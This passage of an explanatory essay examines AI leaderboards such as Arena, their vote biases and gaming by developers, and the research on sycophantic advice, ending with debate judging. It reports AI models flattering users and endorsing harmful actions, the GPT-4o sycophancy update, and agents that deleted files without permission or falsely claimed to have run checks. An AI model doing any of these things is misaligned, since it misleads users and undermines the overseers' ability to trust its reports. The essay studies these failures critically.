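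For ethical reasons, the researchers worked only with recorded votes, not a live leaderboard. The larger effects generally required interference equal to about a tenth of the data. Size protects a ranking only by increasing the effort needed to move it, roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so it should be much harder to move than the smaller rankings for specialised tasks.

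Some of the defences they propose are administrative. A platform can verify voters' identities, look for accounts whose votes consistently help one model, and refuse batches of very similar entries. It can also group requests by type and weight the groups evenly. They also propose changing the formula to give more weight to wins by models that do well overall. In their tests, this cut one strategy's largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

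Changing the formula has a precedent. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, while Nauru uses a variant that gives much less weight to a voter's lower choices. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, strategic behaviour has been effective in Kiribati but appears to have been much less effective in Nauru.

### What a score can claim

Even with honest votes and the right formula, a score reflects the preferences of the particular people who voted. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. In the platform's first nine months, 77% of the conversations were in English.

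The score also depends on the mix of requests. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on small samples of requests from different topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. If more visitors had asked about films, the gap between the scores would have been smaller with the same two models.

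A Bradley–Terry score can therefore claim to estimate the average preference of these voters, on these prompts, against these rivals.

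## Popularity in public voting arenas

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes, according to Arena's own figures. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other companies. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Within eight months of its launch, the evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, although *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring.

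Arena's customers include AI labs whose models it ranks. This gives Arena a financial reason to please those labs, but also a reason to protect the ranking's reputation, because its evaluations would be worth little without that reputation.

What the votes measure directly is popularity. Whether the popular models also have good judgment depends partly on why voters prefer them.

### What sways a vote

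In 2024, GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, shared sixth place on the leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although users' anecdotes suggested that Claude deserved a higher rank. *Does style matter?*, the LMSYS post in which Li and colleagues first corrected the scores for style, attributed part of this discrepancy to length and formatting. The table shows how some models' ranks changed when the regression controlled for length, for formatting (headings, bold text and lists) or for both. Models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank.

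| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. These are log-odds per standard deviation of the difference between two answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would therefore win about 56% of the votes, while one that was one standard deviation higher in its use of lists would win about 51%. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore due to length, since longer answers tend to contain more lists.

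Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) found a similar preference for length in a different arena. Scale, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, has a chat application where people talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally asks them to compare that model's next answer with a rival's, without saying which is which. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the votes, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw figures partly reflect which models write long answers, but a regression that controlled for the models' strength also found that users preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers.

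Scale's users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suspects that people read a long wait as a sign of deeper thought, though it acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. About 89% of its users had a college degree, so the preference for longer answers is evidently not limited to people with little education. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and put OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat in first.

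Both analyses could detect only the features that someone had thought to measure. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues used software to find the features instead. They took seven collections of human preferences, including Arena votes, and removed questions with objectively correct answers. For each collection, they trained a small neural network to describe the differences between paired answers, using about four features per pair from a list of 32. A language model described each feature in words. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

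On Arena, formatting raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points. This is more than the 2024 coefficients suggest, perhaps because the newer analysis excluded mathematics and coding and captured the overall look of an answer instead of counting headings. Refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the clearest cases, one model rightly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in such cases and recomputed the scores, 16 of 30 models' scores changed by at least 50 points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112.

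The penalty for refusals matters more for judgment than the preference for headings does, because a good adviser sometimes has to refuse. But the penalty is not universal. In the HH-RLHF preference dataset, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points.

Voters also differ over uncertainty, which the Berlin wisdom researchers expect a wise adviser to recognise. Raters in HH-RLHF marked answers down by 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. Part of that penalty may be a fair response to evasiveness, since the feature doesn't separate honest doubt from dodging the question. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, but in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting a definite opinion counted against an answer by 8 points. In a fourth collection, saying that the right choice depended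 on the person's preferences and circumstances made almost no difference (1 point), although this is the most important thing to say about many open-ended decisions.

Arena now also corrects for some influences unrelated to writing. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added both new biases to the regression in May.

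### The case for the voters

In July 2026, Arena wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well. This seems right, since a patient is more likely to follow a doctor's instructions when they are written as four numbered steps than when they are buried in a page of prose.

Correcting for simple style features also leaves most of the ranking intact. In the 2024 analysis, one model ranked first and three shared second place. After the full correction, three of these four kept their ranks and the other, Grok-2, fell to fifth. Scale's controls together moved no model by more than three places. Movva and colleagues' features cover content as well as style, but in predicting votes they achieve on average only 67% of the improvement over guessing shown by a large model trained on the same votes. So about a third of what is predictable in these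 votes lies outside the features the researchers could name.

Voters have another advantage over most expert judges because they set the task. Someone who asks for a birthday message to a difficult aunt knows the aunt and can tell at once which of two messages would offend her.

This advantage is smaller when the quality of advice shows only later. Arena's voters can choose as soon as they have read both answers, before anyone has followed advice about, for example, leaving a job. The requests also tend to be easy. Scale rated the difficulty of most of its users' prompts at 3 or below out of 5. It also compared versions of Claude that reason at length before answering with versions that answer directly. The extra reasoning helped on hard prompts, but these were too rare to affect the ranking much, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 26 points lower with it than without it. A popularity ranking based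 on everyday requests can therefore fail to measure the abilities that matter most in a difficult decision.

### Votes compared with facts

Arena itself ran the most direct test of whether its votes track correctness. For its July 2026 factuality ranking, the company sampled about 130,000 text comparisons and extracted the claims that could be checked on the web. AI search agents then estimated how likely each claim was to be true. They checked more than 1.3 million claims from text conversations, of which about 87% were true.

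Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between popularity and factuality, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models by votes did worse as factuality was given more weight. Popularity scores rose over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's models also became steadily more factual. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the past year.

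This measure of factuality has two faults. A model that says nothing informative makes no false claims, so it scores perfectly. The measure also averages over claims, so a wrong date in an aside counts as much as a wrong dose. Arena therefore combines factuality with user votes, giving factuality a default weight of 25%, so that neither an unhelpful model nor an unreliable one can reach the top. Users have to switch this combined ranking on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains.

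Remeli and Hardt's AI judges, by contrast, mostly ranked models in roughly the order of their accuracy. The two findings are compatible because Remeli and Hardt used questions with definite answers, where an answer's quality depended mostly on whether it was correct, whereas Arena's visitors also want drafts, ideas and conversation. Correlations also shrink when competitors are similar, and voters have few errors to notice when every model is correct about 87% of the time.

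Votes that correlate weakly with facts may still reflect more than style. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to divide human preferences into three parts. The first is what a computer program can check, such as whether code runs. The second is what people can put into words for a judge to apply, such as "every step of the argument is justified". The third is what a model trained on the texts and verdicts can predict beyond the first two. They did this for 42 tasks in seven fields, from jokes to patents, using existing human verdicts on texts.

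The reasons behind community votes were the hardest to put into words, and those behind selections by expert editors or prize juries were the easiest. In creative writing, stated criteria accounted for all of the predictable part of experts' best-of lists but only 57% of the predictable part of readers' ratings. The share of the predictable part that stated criteria left unexplained tended to grow with the number of people taking part in a decision.

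One of their tasks closely resembles an Arena vote. On the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Given one accepted and one unaccepted answer, automatic checks of correctness would pick the accepted one at most 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Stated criteria, such as a brief, clear argument, would pick it 65–66% of the time. Askers may not care much about correctness. Alternatively, most answers on the site may be correct, which would leave askers to choose on clarity, and automatic checks may be unreliable for informal mathematics.

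The part of an Arena vote that people cannot explain could be taste, a real sense of quality, or it could be a prejudice that the crowd shares without noticing. Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of many irrelevant features and ruled out several other explanations, but they don't claim to have shown that the remainder is knowledge. Their research is a good reason not to dismiss the unexplained part of the vote, but it gives us no reason to trust it as a measure of judgment.

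### Aiming at the score

A score that tracks quality can stop doing so once people try to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A developer under pressure to climb the leaderboard will add headings if doing so wins as many votes as a difficult improvement in reasoning.

If every developer tailored its models to voters' preferences equally, the ranking would not change, although everyone's answers would have more headings than they need. The ranking is distorted when some developers can do this better than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this happened on Arena. They examined two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers, and found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased variants in private, then published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in one month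 before it released its Llama 4 models.

The researchers disclose that most of them worked for Cohere, which competes with those companies and has its own models on Arena. They credit the organisers with building a valuable resource and suggest the problems may have grown out of a series of small concessions.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several findings but not the number 27. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. To show that smaller companies had access, it cites nine unreleased Cohere models it had helped evaluate in 2025. However, Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's first private testing was for their study.

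They also disagree about how much private testing helps. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be about two standard errors too high on average. If each variant gets 2,000 votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, one standard error is about 8 points and the average inflation is about 16 points. The winner's 95% confidence interval will lie entirely above its true score in roughly half of such trials, compared with one in 40 for a variant chosen in advance.

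LMArena estimates a similar advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, where the same calculation gives 14. It reasonably objects to a simulation by Singh and colleagues that found a boost of more than 100 points, because the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores varied. An advantage of 16 points means winning 52% of comparisons instead of 50%. That can still affect a model's rank, since five of the 13 models on Scale's leaderboard were within about 15 points of one another.

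If the old votes still count, another 2,000 new votes will halve the score's inflation to 8 points, and it will be below 2 points once the model has 20,000 votes in total. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

New votes do not remove the advantage when the variants really differ in popularity. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring of 27 variants will appear about 43 points above the average, and about 37 of those points will reflect real popularity and remain after further voting. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That view is reasonable if the winning variant is more popular because it is more useful. But if it won by writing longer answers and refusing less often, the developer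 has used Arena to find the variant that benefits most from voters' weaknesses.

Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models that Meta released after those tests, shows how differently two versions of a model can rank. Meta announced it in April 2025 with an Arena score that put it second on the leaderboard, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when Arena added it. Luck in picking the best of 27 versions is unlikely to explain a difference of thirty places, so the experimental version must have been much better at winning votes. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one people could use.

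Developers can also train on the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models appeared in 40.9% of comparisons, not 8.8%. The numbers differ largely because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the others with downloadable weights brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

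Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts with an AI judge. LMArena objects that this test involves no human votes. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about the leaderboard, though a gain on a test that imitates Arena would probably carry over to Arena itself.

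Arena has since published more direct evidence from image generation. In October 2026, it reported that training the image model FLUX.2-dev on five million Arena votes, together with explicit quality criteria, had taken it to second place on the live ranking. Such a gain can come from making a model's output work better. In November, Arena trained a model to build applications, using a reward that came only from AI agents testing the applications, and the model gained 50 Arena points. However, voters can try an application for themselves, which they cannot do with most advice.

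Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms:

- publish every score, including those of private variants
- limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time
- retire open and closed models at equal rates
- choose which models to compare in the way that reduces uncertainty fastest
- list every model that Arena has retired.

The first two would reduce the advantage of private testing on Arena, but a developer could still train a model to please voters by using feedback from its own users.

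### When one bias replaces another

If voters reward length too much, developers can penalise it in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model from Meta, with three billion parameters, to earn high scores from a second model that predicts human preferences. In some runs they subtracted points for length.

The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, without changing accuracy on a multiple-choice test. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems.

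This is probably because qualifications take up words, so a model trained to be brief can save space by dropping them. The preference-predicting models already tend to reward confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for this effect, in which removing the reward for one superficial feature redirects the training towards others that are correlated with it.

Flattery could be another substitute, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers looked at 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Telling people that they are wrong seems to take more explanation, so a length penalty might favour answers that side with them. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect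 on sycophancy.

This was a single small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Detecting such effects is a more general problem. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none included enough information about other features to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it to another feature.

That experiment concerned training, but a leaderboard that corrects for style creates a similar incentive. Once length no longer raises the score, developers who aim at the corrected score have more reason to work on features the correction doesn't cover. Arena collects votes on finished models' answers, so it could detect a shift towards overconfidence if it tracked confidence alongside popularity.

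### Ranking what models do

In 2026 Arena began to supplement votes with records of users' behaviour. Agent Arena, which opened in June, ranks models that carry out longer tasks such as writing software. Arena says the ranking uses signals such as whether people download the resulting files, ask for another attempt, express disapproval or successfully correct the model. A person who downloads a file probably has a use for it, which is better evidence than a preference between two texts.

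The Alignment Index followed in October. It uses 90,000 real sessions to compare 27 models on failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but even the best sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. Users may not notice such failures, so their votes would often not reflect them.

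Behavioural signals can also reward the wrong thing. Agent Arena's first measure of steerability counted only how often a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user's correction. A model got no credit for getting things right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to score. In September, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it can judge. Two weeks later, it corrected a similar fault in its measure of how well models recover from failed computer commands.

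Arena could find these faults because a coding session contains most of the evidence, such as a failed command or a request the user had to repeat. A conversation about whether to emigrate contains much less. The user may thank the model and leave, and the session will look the same whether the advice was wise or foolish.

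## Agreement between adviser and advised

In a public arena, the voter is usually the person who asked the question, and sometimes the question is about something they did. The two answers they choose between may then be a flattering and an unflattering account of their own behavior.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising someone when the facts or the situation call for correction. Suppose two people ask an adviser whether they were wrong to cancel dinner with a friend at an hour's notice. One had a fever, and the other had a better invitation but told the friend they had a fever. "You did nothing wrong" is a fair answer to the first person and a sycophantic answer to the second. Counting how often an adviser agrees therefore can't, on its own, distinguish fair agreement from sycophancy.

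Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts mostly accepted that endorsing a person's mistaken position counts, but they were divided over gentler behaviour such as softening criticism. Rankings also differ between tests, with Google's Gemini ranked the most sycophantic model in a test of whether models abandon correct facts when a user objects, and the least sycophantic in a test of replies to personal problems.

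### How often models take the user's side

The best-known study of personal advice is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 language models on three collections of text:

- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong (in all 2,000, the forum had blamed the poster)
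- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, averaged over the first two collections, according to Stanford's (2026) summary of the research. This appears to be a difference in percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that humans endorsed the action in 39% of the general requests and that individual models were 38 to 55 points higher. The average model therefore endorsed about 87%. On the forum posts, models sided with the poster 51% of the time, with rates from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. They endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

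One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the poster they had done nothing wrong and called their intention to clean up commendable.

The rates for general requests exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which left a median of 885 answers per model. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included the rest. On the forum posts, the human rate is 0% because the researchers chose posts that the forum had condemned. A second group of strangers would probably have excused a few of them, so some of the 51% is ordinary disagreement between judges.

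A more basic objection concerns the humans, whose answers to the general requests came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title. People go to r/AmITheAsshole to argue about blame, and they don't have to maintain a relationship with the poster. In a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University similarly doubted that such comments capture real social interaction, and added that humans are also likely to be sycophantic.

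Cheng and colleagues conceded in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. The results also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers as the baseline. They left open whether friends and relatives would have agreed with the user more. The study is therefore good evidence that these models took the user's side more than disinterested strangers do, but not that they flatter more than a friend would.

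### What agreement does to the person and the rating

The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. The objection about Reddit applies less to these experiments because they compare two kinds of reply with each other.

In the first, 804 people each read one of four dilemmas adapted from forum posts, such as a dispute over household responsibilities. The forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the poster and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten one that followed the forum's reasoning. The replies were also either warm or machine-like in tone. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. On seven-point scales, they rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends, and how good the reply was.

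The second experiment, with 801 people, used only the machine-like replies. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

For the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to do the opposite. The table shows how much the agreeing replies changed each rating, in points on the seven-point scale.

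| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, agreeing replies raised people's belief that they had been right by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 28%, 21% and 10%. People rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

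Neither changing the tone of the reply nor labelling it as AI-written significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although participants trusted the replies less and rated them lower when they thought an AI had written them.

Asking judges to reward impartiality may not help, because they may not recognise it. Participants called the agreeing model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Yet in the live chats, fewer than 10% of the agreeing model's messages mentioned considering the other person's point of view. Considering other perspectives is part of the common wisdom model, so participants gave higher ratings to the adviser that did less of what wisdom researchers look for.

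The live-chat experiment is limited because nobody established who had been in the wrong. The agreeing model backed everyone and the critical model condemned everyone, regardless of how they had behaved. Some of the agreement was therefore probably warranted, and some of the agreeing model's higher ratings may have come from people who rightly resented the critical model. The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

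### Praise or the absence of criticism

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral adviser by removing affirming language from a model's replies in a second step. They had 391 people discuss a personal problem with either the neutral version or a sycophantic one. People rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (by 0.73). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not statistically significant.

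In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version. The outcomes are not quite the same as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but the result suggests that part of the effect they found came from the critical replies pushing people towards an apology.

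Ibrahim and colleagues also ran, in effect, a small tournament. Five hundred people briefly discussed a problem of their own with three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. If the researchers had asked people to pick the most objective adviser, a different model might therefore have won.

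Making an already agreeable model more agreeable seems to do little for user satisfaction. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One had its default behaviour, one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and two had instructions to be agreeable to different degrees. Satisfaction on a five-point scale averaged 4.41 for the default version and 3.76 for the accuracy-first version. The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already agreeable. The default matched the user's opinion 72–80% of the time in tests where a neutral model would match it half the time.

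Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%. Participants did not see these tests, and the instructions may have changed the models' tone as well as their opinions, so the results don't show that people prefer errors. But a ranking by satisfaction would have put the most reliable version last and barely separated the other three.

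Obvious flattery can also reduce trust in an adviser. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found three components in people's impressions of sycophancy. Fawning was associated with lower trust (correlations of about −0.3), excitement was associated with higher trust (about 0.25), and uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust. An adviser trying to win votes would therefore do better to sound enthusiastic without fawning.

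### Who votes, and on what question

If people rate agreement this highly, their recorded choices between answers should show a strong preference for it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three datasets of such choices. They work at Meta, which has some stake in whether such data causes sycophancy.

Their method tries to separate sycophancy from warranted agreement. An AI grader labels each claim a user makes, for instance as valid, invalid or contested, then places each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In one check, the grader matched the majority of three researchers on 275 of 299 examples. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than its rival, and the difference between the two in percentage points. The last column covers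 only invalid moral claims. An example would be the claim that a forgotten anniversary entitles someone to read their partner's messages.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

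The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is justified. When users made valid factual claims, agreement was preferred by a margin of about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Invalid moral claims are more revealing because a good adviser should usually challenge them. In response to these, Arena's voters strongly preferred the more agreeable answer, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

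Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on who judges the answers and what they are asked to do. Arena's voters choose whichever answer they prefer. For HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers so that researchers could study how values differ. An Arena user who makes a bad moral claim will often also judge the answer that challenges it. Arena's margin also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

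This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the datasets also differ in their questions and answers. The figures for particular kinds of claim may be based on little more than 100 comparisons. If so, Arena's 23.4 would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Some of that figure may also reflect voters' dislike of refusals, since refusing a request is one way of challenging the person who made it. Movva and colleagues found that this dislike was strong on Arena.

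The modest overall margins are compatible with the large effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Their participants judged advice about their own behaviour, or about behaviour they had spent several minutes imagining was their own, and each saw a reply that clearly backed or clearly blamed them. Ordinary pairs of answers differ much less, and in 40–70% of the comparisons in the table they were equally agreeable. Voters therefore seem to prefer flattery when they are the person being judged and the rival answer is critical. Flattery has much less effect when the question is put differently or to someone else. The friend whose dinner was cancelled for a better invitation would probably not vote for "You did nothing wrong". A direct test would show the same two answers to the person who asked, the other party and a stranger, but neither study did this.

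The wording of the question matters for AI judges too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write marking criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to satisfy such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. When the researchers chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

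Competitors also flatter more when they know something about the person they are advising. Giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Developers can evidently make models much less sycophantic than the average model Cheng and colleagues tested between March and August 2025.

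### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its users' votes and its expert testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included several training changes, one of which was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

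Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. However, some of the experts who spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable test results and user data. It relied on the data and launched the update.

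The GPT‑4o update reached users on 24 and 25 April, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, attributed the error to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

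The episode is a rare case where users and experts assessed the same model and the developer later said publicly who had been right. Users can notice flattery, since their feedback after the launch helped alert OpenAI. They may have needed more than a few conversations to tire of it, or the small test may have missed those who disliked it.

The experts did better, although OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company has since promised to let such impressions block a launch even when user tests look good. Whether that is a good rule depends on how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for that.

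## Persuasiveness in debate tournaments

Competitive debating tries to keep the judge's own opinions out of the verdict. A judge who favours nuclear power should be able to give the win to a team that attacked it, and still favour it afterwards. The contest rewards persuasiveness. Persuasive debaters sometimes lead judges to the truth, but the clearest evidence for this comes from debates where each side had an informed opponent and could prove that its quotations were real.

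### What the judges score

WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) contains the rules of the World Universities Debating Championships. Each debate has four teams of two, with two teams on each side. The organisers announce the motion and the sides 15 minutes beforehand, and the debaters prepare without coaches or the internet. Each debater then speaks for seven minutes. The judges give each speaker a mark out of 100 and rank the teams, which earn three, two, one or no points.

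Judges have to imagine being an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news closely but has no specialist knowledge, has no settled view on the motion, and doesn't fall for fallacies. Few real people, if any, are like this, according to the manual. A speech that would stir up a real crowd by irrational means should therefore earn no credit. In this respect a debate win is better evidence of good reasoning than a vote in a public arena, where voters can choose for any reason.

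The same rule makes judges ignore much of what they know. An economist judging a debate on rent control has to overlook a figure for Berlin rents that they know is wrong, unless an opponent challenges it or any newspaper reader would find it absurd. WSDC, the equivalent championship for schools, also asks judges to put aside their opinions and specialist knowledge. This is fair to the debaters, whose results would otherwise depend on which judge they got. But it also means that a team can win with a false claim that nobody challenged.

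Debaters are assigned their sides, so the contest doesn't test another part of judgment, deciding what to support. A debater who argues brilliantly for a bad policy has done what the contest requires. Having to defend unfamiliar positions may well teach people to consider other perspectives, as wisdom researchers recommend, but the marks don't measure whether debaters consider them when making their own decisions.

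Even careful judges may disagree about who won a debate. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025), five professional annotators assessed 51 informal debates, most of them between a person and a language model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.86 on features of the arguments, such as whether the reasons were relevant, but only 0.41 on who won. Trained tournament judges might agree more, but the result suggests that judges can see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently.

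### Believing the side one argues

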